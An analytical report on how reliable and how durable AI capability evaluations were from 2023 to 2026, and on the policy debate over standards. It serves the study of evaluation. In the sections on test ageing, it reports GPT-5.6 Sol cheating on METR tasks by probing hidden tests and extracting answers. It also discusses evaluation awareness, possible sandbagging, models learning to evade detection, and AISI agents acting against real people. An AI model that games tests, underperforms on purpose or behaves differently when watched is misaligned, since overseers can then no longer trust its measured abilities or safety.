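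People in the field had not agreed on terms for their tests. In comments to NIST, Apollo Research noted that practices such as evaluation, red teaming and benchmarking had few authoritative or widely recognised definitions, and suggested some of its own.

### What can twelve failures prove?

Suppose that testers give a model 12 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. The chance of 12 failures in a row is then (1 − p)^12. Testers want to know how large p could be without making that result very surprising, and they usually draw the line at a chance of 5%:

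(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

Twelve failures in 12 attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 22%, and a model with a 20% success rate would fail all 12 attempts about 7% of the time.

With no successes in a large number of trials, n, the bound is roughly 3 divided by n, so it shrinks as testers run more trials. To claim that an event is less likely than 1 in 10,000, they need about 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 trials in which it never happens. If it happens once, they need about 47,000. A computer can put 30,000 short questions to a model quite cheaply. But METR's suite produced 48 runs in total, with people overseeing them, and a laboratory trial with thousands of novices is not feasible.

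Even these figures overstate how far the tests of 2023 could be trusted, because the formula assumes independent trials. METR's team chose its 12 tasks by hand, and each agent used the same software throughout. If that software handled web pages badly, the agent would fail every task that needed a browser, and those failures would provide little more information than a single one. The team had also set the models to give their most likely answer at each step, so repeating a task would tend to produce the same result and wouldn't help much.

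The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an exam. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set. But real attacks don't come from that set. Attackers look for whatever the model does best and return to it, so their results may be much better than the test average.

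The number of attempts also matters. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. A service with millions of users could meet a guarantee "under normal use conditions" and still cause a good deal of harm.

### Does a failed test show that the ability is missing?

All these calculations concern the model as the testers set it up, but other people can set it up differently, and often better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers and users can apply after the main training. It sorts them into five types: giving the model tools, prompting it better, building software around it (known as scaffolding), generating several solutions and selecting the best, and generating better data for further training.

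These techniques help with different tasks, so the team compared them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a web browser raises a model's score as much as five times the training computation would, its gain is 5. Most of the techniques in the review had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

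The review ran no new experiments, and gains on ordinary benchmarks may not carry over to building weapons or breaking into computers. But even a rough estimate of this size is a problem for a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned using a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify models of concern. With a fivefold gain, a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations could match one at that threshold on some tasks, and many people besides the developer could do the extra work.

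Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had based a decision on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated what the model could help people do.

From cases like this, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. A model that fails a task might still succeed with better prompts, tools or training, and testers have no principled way to know that they have found the best setup. A model that can do most parts of a dangerous task might also learn the missing part from material in its prompt.

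Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one, but how weak depends on how good the search was. Suppose testers believe there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. If their methods would reveal it in 80% of the models that have it, a failed attempt should lower their estimate to about 8%. If the methods would work on only 20% of such models, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. These numbers are invented. The main problem with the results of 2023 is that nobody had measured how often the methods found an ability that a model had. There was little reason to assume a high success rate, since ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4, and Anthropic believed it could have helped ARC find more in Anthropic's models.

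How thorough the search for a model's abilities must be also depends on the purpose of the test. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need only be better than attackers at getting results from the model. A developer can give testers an advantage, such as a version without safety training or the right to fine-tune the model, but the advantage disappears if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart consider risks from a model acting on its own much harder to assess. Such a model might use abilities that no tester had found, or fail on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested.

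Predicting dangerous abilities before they appear is harder still. Barnett and Thiergart note that early safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on testing for a milder "precursor" ability that should appear before the dangerous one, with the company acting when testers found it. This fails if the gap between the two is shorter than the interval between tests, or if both appear together. In December 2023, METR's team had already said that its results could not rule out dangerous agents in the near future. Its suite recorded partly completed tasks, which can show how close a model is to succeeding, but one round of tests on four agents gives very little basis for a trend.

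### A certificate or an alarm?

In 2024 AISI, which by then had one of the largest teams doing this work, judged the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a ‘certification’ function", meaning that outside testers could not give confident assurance that a system was safe. It also said it was a long way from being able to claim that its tests got as much out of a model as a motivated person could. AISI had good reason to present its work as valuable, so this admission deserves some weight. Certification was certainly out of reach in 2023 if it still was a year later.

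AISI kept testing anyway, because test results have uses besides certifying a model. It planned its tests in three tiers. Automated tests would cover many subjects within a few days. If they revealed something surprising or worrying, testers would spend a week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand, with some help from experts. Findings that still looked serious would lead to several weeks of full expert red teaming and possibly an uplift study.

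A test needs much less accuracy to prompt further work than to certify safety. A false alarm leads to a few weeks of extra work. A real success is informative straight away, since METR would have learned more from one agent that carried out a complete phishing attack than from any number of failures. This is the best argument against concluding from the 2023 record that the tests were useless.

But quick tests can also miss an ability, and then nobody starts the slow ones. AISI's open scientific questions included whether cheap tests would produce false negatives and how far their results could stand in for those of expensive ones. A sensible precaution is to make the tasks in quick tests easier than the dangerous activity itself, as METR did by choosing tasks it thought were simpler than surviving in the wild. This causes more false alarms, which is acceptable if they lead to closer examination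 but much less so if they lead to a ban.

### Is aviation a fair comparison?

A tester of dangerous capabilities has to show that no prompt, tool or training method will make a model do something harmful. Users can enter any text, and nobody limits them to the inputs that were tested. Aircraft engineers have an easier problem in this respect, because they only need to show that a wing will hold within a certain range of speeds, loads and temperatures, and the airline then keeps the plane within that range. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately leave the uses of generative AI open, which makes it hard to define what to measure, and that the same input can produce different outputs.

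If this is right, some of the guarantees in the essay may never be available for general-purpose models, however mature the field becomes. But part of the difficulty is avoidable. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit who uses it and which tools it has, and testers can then examine it under those conditions, which comes closer to testing an aircraft within its permitted range. This doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, because users can change those conditions. Testers should still cover the variations they already know about, such as the format of a question, however large the input space is.

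Others objected to the idea that the science had to start from scratch. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for researchers in the field, applauded the call for a science of evaluation but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". A few months later, Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, looked to cognitive science for methods but acknowledged that they are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats AI assessment as a measurement problem of the kind that psychologists and examiners have studied for a century, in which people observe a score and infer the ability behind it, sometimes wrongly.

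The essay had credited earlier work on fairness audits and benchmarks, so the complaint is only partly deserved. The field had better tools to borrow in 2023 than the word "nascent" suggests, but tools that testers had not yet adopted did not make their published scores more reliable.

Weidinger and colleagues give examples of what AI evaluation might borrow from older fields. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and people came to understand temperature better as they built better instruments. The car industry at first blamed drivers for accidents, later measured how well a car protects the people inside it, and later still added pedestrians and cyclists. In both cases, the measurement and the idea of what to measure improved together. By this standard, a changing test is a normal part of a science, provided each version corrects known faults in the last. Weidinger and colleagues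 contrast this with AI's habit of quickly producing new benchmarks and expecting them to be obsolete within months.

### How reliable were results in 2025 and 2026?

In March 2025, Weidinger and colleagues still described the evaluation ecosystem as "not yet mature". They wrote that many questions about safety and performance in real use had no valid and reliable evaluations. The ten authors included people at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry. It applied to generative AI in general, including its use in medicine and law, and not only to severe risks.

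Results also remained sensitive to the prompt after 2023. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes earlier research as showing that prompt design is part of the evaluation and is not neutral. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still calls the problem well documented, although it also reviews many methods for reducing it.

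A later example comes from the forum post *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, which describes giving five frontier models the BBQ questions that had misled Anthropic in 2023. When the questions were multiple choice, an average of 83% of answers were safe, and the models differed by up to 8.4 points. When the models answered in their own words, the average was 99.2% and they differed by less than 2.5 points. A buyer comparing these models on bias would have seen a meaningful difference only in the multiple-choice results.

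The most experienced testers still differed in how well they elicited a model's capabilities. According to the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, while METR got 0.51 from the same model. The post acknowledges that its examples are cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. But a more than twofold difference between competent teams is a wide margin of error if a threshold lies between their scores.

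Researchers have made more progress on grading. Language models can now grade free-form answers, and Hua and colleagues found that the models' grades agreed closely with people's. This makes tests less dependent on exact wording, but the grading models also need to be checked. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes growing research on how biased and reliable these models are as graders, including methods for estimating the uncertainty in their rankings.

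Most published test results were hard to repeat or check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the form of the prompt or how much randomness the model's answers contained. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. When a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers had filled in none.

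## How quickly did the tests go out of date?

Even a reliable test can stop being useful. Between 2023 and 2026 this happened in several ways, sometimes within months of a test's release. Some tests became saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the test to tell them apart. Others turned out to have faulty questions, or answers that had leaked into the models' training data. The models also changed in kind, so tests written for programs that answer questions had to be used on programs that work alone for hours and may recognise that they are being tested.

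### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The clearest record of saturation comes from METR, the organisation that tested GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks in 2023. A percentage on an exam means little once the exam becomes easy, so METR wanted a unit that would still apply when the questions changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposes using the time a task takes humans. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long the successful ones take, so the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on any model. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead.

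METR then gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, with six runs at each, and fits a curve relating success to human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the work is. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

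According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. According to the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth might have accelerated since 2024.

To find h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are six that take eight hours each, and a model passes all six at the first attempt. With b = 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would do this about 33% of the time, and a model with a 400-hour horizon about 89% of the time. A perfect record is therefore consistent with horizons that differ by a factor of ten.

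METR reached this point in early 2026, although it had introduced a larger suite only in January. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the suite as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by 5 March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

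The next problem was cheating, which METR (2026) defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. The model's estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
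|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals roughly 18 months of progress. A rule restricting models with a horizon above 24 hours would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under the first treatment but would have under the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

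### The UK's cyber tests

The UK's AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute, measures hacking ability in a similar way. It gives models self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and tracks the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, so the forecast of how fast the tests would age had also gone out of date.

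This suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in other exercises. The limit makes results comparable over time, but the published figures understate what an attacker using more tokens could achieve.

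AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI responded with harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI said it took five months to design, build and secure, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

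That prediction failed at the first use, when GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, in a median time of about 15 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The result is weaker evidence about real attacks than the headlines suggested. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But these caveats don't make the range any more useful for comparing the next few models. It clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but models went from never solving it to always solving it, so it didn't provide the gradual warning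 that Shevlane and colleagues had wanted from tests of varied difficulty.

### Flaws that survived expert review

Two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, became de facto standards, and OpenAI published audits of both. The audits show what can happen when people closely examine a widely used test. Neither benchmark tests for a dangerous capability, but SWE-bench Verified had some connection with safety rules. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety framework.

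Each problem in these benchmarks comes from a real software project. The model receives a description of a bug or a requested feature and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests, which were usually written to check the original human solution. The first SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair problems, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three reviewers for each. The 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

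By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could easily have looked like a slowdown in model progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution using any other name would fail.

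That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately get.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, because developers train models on the public software projects that the tasks come from. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, which it had memorized from the project's release notes. Because faulty tests lowered scores and leaks raised them, nobody could correct a score by adding or subtracting a few points.

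OpenAI is not a neutral judge of a benchmark that marks down its own models, but its audit included evidence of leaks in those models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed". In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The research organisation CAIS also adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

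The replacement lasted about five months. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. If so, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, some of which had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

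A standards committee would probably not have done better than the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified problem by problem. A committee today might have better tools. OpenAI used AI agents to find many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro, and it thinks such faults have recently become easier to detect.

### When the models changed in kind

In early 2023, testers could mostly treat a model as a system that received a question and wrote an answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, emerged in late 2024 and made the computing budget part of the measurement. AISI found that performance on its cyber ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A 2023 standard that fixed the questions and wording but not the token budget would have omitted one of the settings that later mattered most.

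Agents can also interfere with the test itself, which a model answering multiple-choice questions cannot do. In one METR task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Another change is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking a model to tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations. In 2025 experiments, leading models did this well above chance, though less reliably than people. Researchers can also look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

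A model may recognise a test without adjusting its behaviour to it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, which one would not expect from a model carefully trying to look harmless. But testers should allow for the possibility of adjustment when they read a reassuring result. A model that holds back on a capability test will score below its real ability, and one that behaves well only under observation will look safer than it is.

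METR took some comfort from the open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would presumably notice worse. If future models showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. This makes it hard to set a pass mark, because fewer recorded violations could mean either a safer model or a better-hidden problem. More test questions of the old kind would do little to settle which it is, and METR thinks that a traditional test before release cannot settle it. It thinks outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

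### How the ageing compares with drafting time

An international standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. If the length of task that models can do doubles every seven months, it grows over those 36 months by a factor of

2^(36/7) ≈ 35

and if it doubles every four months, by a factor of

2^(36/4) = 2^9 = 512.

METR's estimated time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a roughly 180-fold increase in just under three years. Because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, the increase could be anywhere from about 80-fold to 1,000-fold. A committee that started work when GPT-4 appeared and planned on the seven-month doubling trend would have underestimated the change.

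A determined committee could have left enough room in the test. Starting from 4 minutes, it would have had to commission tasks that took a person over 2 hours on the slower trend and about 34 hours on the faster one. Starting from 12 hours in 2026, it would need tasks of about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks, on the slower trend. On the faster trend it would need tasks of about 6,100 hours, or three working years, so timing one person at one task would take as long as drafting the standard.

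A committee that finished in 18 months would still face growth of about 6-fold or 23-fold, and SWE-bench Verified was useful for only 18 months. Governments faced the same time pressure. In July, Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported that models were outpacing cyber benchmarks shortly before a US deadline of 1 August for new testing standards.

These figures describe tidy software tasks that a computer can mark, and models have improved less at messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A model with an 11-hour horizon on METR's suite should complete more than half of tasks of these lengths if they resemble those in the suite. *The Most Important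 Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like these that extrapolating METR's results greatly overstates what models can do in real research. This is a fair objection to treating a 500-fold increase in task length as a 500-fold increase in danger, but the tests still ran out of difficult tasks.

Tests of messier work could last longer. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on that task, but the score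 depends on the staff's opinion. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted tests that depended little on the evaluator's judgement, but models saturated those tests fastest.

Saturation also does less damage to a pass mark than to a ranking. If a committee had set its limit at a dangerous ability, the rule would have been meant to catch every model that reached it, even if all the leading models did. But testers in 2023 mostly had easier substitutes for dangerous abilities, such as METR's 12 tasks.

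### What aged slowly

The list of hazards has changed much less than the tests. Two years after Shevlane and colleagues drew up their list, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, still focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. It describes the exact benchmarks as evolving rapidly, as harder ones replace those that models saturate.

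The report's general methods also look fairly durable. A developer can compare a new model with an older one it has judged safe, test for a skill that experts consider the main obstacle to an attack, or simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model. An old benchmark can remain useful for the comparison, because a small new model that fails it is probably weaker than the models that pass. The simulation needs new participants and current models each time, but its basic design can stay the same.

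Measurements of human performance last too. If an expert needed three hours for a task in 2024, that remains true however good the models become. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with its larger suite, most of the new figures fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR could not easily re-estimate all 33 models in the original set, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Human completion times are also scarcest where testers now need them most. AISI, for example, had only a few for its six longest cyber tasks.

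Testers needed isolated environments even more in 2026 than in 2023, but the design of those environments had to change. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI added before resuming most of its work. A 2023 rule requiring secure isolation would still have applied after this, but a detailed technical specification from that year might well have needed rewriting.

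Ageing is therefore a strong argument against writing particular tests and pass marks into a standard, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to test for these hazards. A process standard can still go out of date if it assumes that one round of testing before release is enough. For example, AISI's results for an early version of Mythos Preview no longer described what the model could do once AISI received a newer version under the same name. The newer version was the first model to complete both of the ranges AISI then had.

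## Should standards have waited for the science?

The tests were useful only for a short time, which is a reason not to write particular tests into a rule, but it doesn't settle when drafting should have begun. A government in 2023 could have started drafting at once and accepted a weak first edition, or paid for research and drafted later. Both courses had serious advocates, several of whom recommended parts of each.

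### Could an early standard have frozen the field?

The best-known argument for waiting is the ossification warning from Anderljung and colleagues, who also feared excessive or badly aimed burdens on developers.

If standards ossified, it would probably be through steps familiar from other industries. A regulator names a test. Developers hire staff to run it, auditors sell services built around it, and companies that have passed it have certificates to protect. When someone builds a better test, the old one stays in force because everyone who invested in it has a reason to keep it, and the regulator has to repeat the consultation that produced the first rule before switching.

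Keeping a standard voluntary may not prevent lock-in, because a voluntary test can still become binding, or close to it. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, described how this happens in comments to NIST. Federal agencies often make compliance with NIST standards a condition of a contract, and states copy the standards into law. Courts use them to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Investors and insurers may also insist on them. NetChoice was arguing mainly that NIST lacked the legal authority for such guidance, but these uses would make a bad test hard to remove whoever had issued it.

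Anderljung and colleagues gave their warning while discussing what should be in place before governments use strict enforcement, such as penalties and licences. They concluded from it that governments should invest soon in standards and evaluation methods, and should update the requirements regularly with technical advice. Their warning therefore supports delaying penalties more than delaying the drafting of standards.

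A weak test can also do harm by reassuring people. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside testers to have enough time, money and information, partly because a shallow audit could give false assurance. The harm depends on what people do with the result. If a company was going to release its model anyway, passing a weak test changes nothing. But if the company skips identity checks on its customers because the model passed, the test has made the public less safe. So it matters a good deal whether a standard treats a pass as permission or only treats a failure as a reason to stop. In 2023, testers could rarely show that a model lacked an ability, so a pass justified very little.

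The remaining worry was that standards would favor the large companies. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and said its designers should combat this, for instance with subsidies for smaller developers. NetChoice complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would consolidate power in a few technology giants. Evaluation standards posed a more specific danger, because the large companies held most of the expertise and a committee drafting in 2023 would largely have written down their methods.

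If public bodies wait to set a standard, the companies' methods become normal practice anyway, and nobody outside the companies has had a chance to object. Waiting helps only if outsiders use the time to build their own expertise, which costs money.

### Anthropic's sequence: fund, disclose, standardise

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, from June 2023, set out the clearest plan for a middle course, one that Anthropic itself would have had to comply with. It proposed that the US government first fund research on better evaluations. In the near term, the government would require companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public. "In the long term", agencies such as NIST could set standards and benchmarks for companies to follow.

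Anthropic asked policymakers not to define "static standards" and, at least in the near term, to treat the search for a model's abilities as joint research between auditors and laboratories instead of a compliance exercise. Its reason was that many people outside the laboratories believed AI evaluation was more mature than it was and that precise tests existed for the things policymakers cared about. "Neither of these things are true," it wrote. To show the effort involved, it cited the bias benchmark BBQ, which had taken seven doctoral students and a professor six months, or about 2.5 person-years of work, and still had no working public version for developers to run.

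Anthropic also wanted some requirements for companies before the science was ready. It wanted the government to require outside red teaming before the release of advanced systems, even though no standard method existed, provided that good outside testers were available before the duty began. It wanted developers to register large training runs with their governments in advance, and suggested 10^26 operations as a plausible threshold for the time being. Anthropic called computing power an imperfect proxy, but accepted it as a crude early measure where no good test of capability existed.

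However, Anthropic recognised that some rules would come too early. It said developers could not comply with a mandate for interpretable models (models whose internal workings people can explain), and that nobody knew how to measure interpretability. Its proposals therefore followed the rough principle that the government could impose a duty early if companies could carry it out, even imperfectly, but should wait if compliance was impossible or nobody could tell whether a company had complied.

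The plan is weakest at its last stage, which has no date and no criterion for when it has been reached. Once research had produced a risk threshold, the government would require all models to be tested against it, and a company would have to halt deployment of any model that exceeded the threshold without sufficient safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid this could always say that the research was unfinished.

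In February 2024, Axios reported that Anthropic had urged NIST to spend its "limited resources" on "a robust and standardized benchmark for generative AI systems". This request was more definite than the 2023 plan but compatible with it, since a shared benchmark need not have a pass mark or stay fixed. It suggests that Anthropic saw a use for some common tests well before the science was mature.

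Anthropic became more cautious when a legislature proposed to enforce safety rules. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators in a letter to reduce the state's power to act before harm occurred and to rely more on liability afterwards. It argued that the field needed experimentation and that the state might well be wrong about which precautions worked. Legislators amended the bill, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

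An advantage of liability when the science is young is that nobody has to specify the right test in advance. But after a disaster, a court would still have to decide whether the developer had tested its model properly, using much the same evidence that a standards committee lacked. A company also cannot pay for a pandemic out of its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the harm would justify.

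### The British government's condition

The UK government took a more openly cautious position in its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation. It expected that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once people understood the risks better. But it argued that binding rules introduced too soon might fail to deal with the risks, go out of date quickly or hold back innovation. In the meantime, it would rely on existing regulators, voluntary commitments by companies and the work of its new AI Safety Institute.

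The second of these predictions has held up well for rules that name particular tests. But the position, like Anthropic's reference to the long term, doesn't specify when to act. Understanding can always improve, so a minister can't tell when the condition "once we understand the risks better" has been met. The UK was at least funding research that might meet its condition, whereas a government that waited without funding any would only have postponed the decision.

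### What companies told NIST

American businesses had two chances in 2024 to tell NIST how specific its guidance should be. The first was a general request for comments under the executive order, which drew 202 replies. According to Axios, technology companies broadly asked for rules that were not too strict or prescriptive and that fit with other countries' rules. Google wanted a general roadmap, and Amazon wanted guidance informed by existing technical standards. Most of these requests concerned the cost of compliance and had little to do with whether the tests worked.

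The second chance came that summer, when the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published AI 800-1, its draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. This time some replies addressed the science. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA, pointed out that the institute had acknowledged serious gaps in measurement but had not adjusted its recommendations to match. They proposed that NIST label any recommendation that depended on future research as "aspirational" and separate it from what developers could usefully do immediately. They worried that legislators, who often treat NIST's advice as a baseline, would otherwise turn the whole document into law.

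The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the draft gave no specific guidance on how to conduct a red-teaming test, although the executive order had called for guidelines to enable developers to do so. It also faulted NIST for not using established consensus standards. Companies that expect a rule may prefer a precise one because vague duties are harder to plan for.

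Trade associations have an interest in lighter regulation, so their opinion that the science was immature is weak evidence on its own, but here it agreed with what NIST had written about its own draft. The SIIA proposal is also better than a choice between acting and waiting, since it would allow one document to contain both firm advice and questions still under study. But calling a practice aspirational doesn't oblige anyone to make it feasible, and the label can remain in the document for as long as a bad test could.

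### The case for starting early

People who opposed waiting mostly agreed that the tests were immature. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues called the field "still an early science" in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, but described rules for risk evaluation as "crucially time-sensitive". They expected models to approach dangerous thresholds soon, and proposed an international body of developers and independent evaluators to coordinate testing and produce standards.

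The most useful argument from Gruetzemacher and colleagues is that evaluation can get worse while standards wait. If a government requires an accredited organisation to evaluate each model but says little about how, developers will tend to choose the evaluator that demands least, since its approval is worth as much as any other. Strict evaluators lose business. Because the remaining evaluators find few problems, companies see less need to spend money looking for them, and anyone who does find one becomes less welcome. The researchers feared that this process would get harder to reverse the longer it ran. Countries could also copy the least demanding practice available, because there was no authoritative standard to compare it with.

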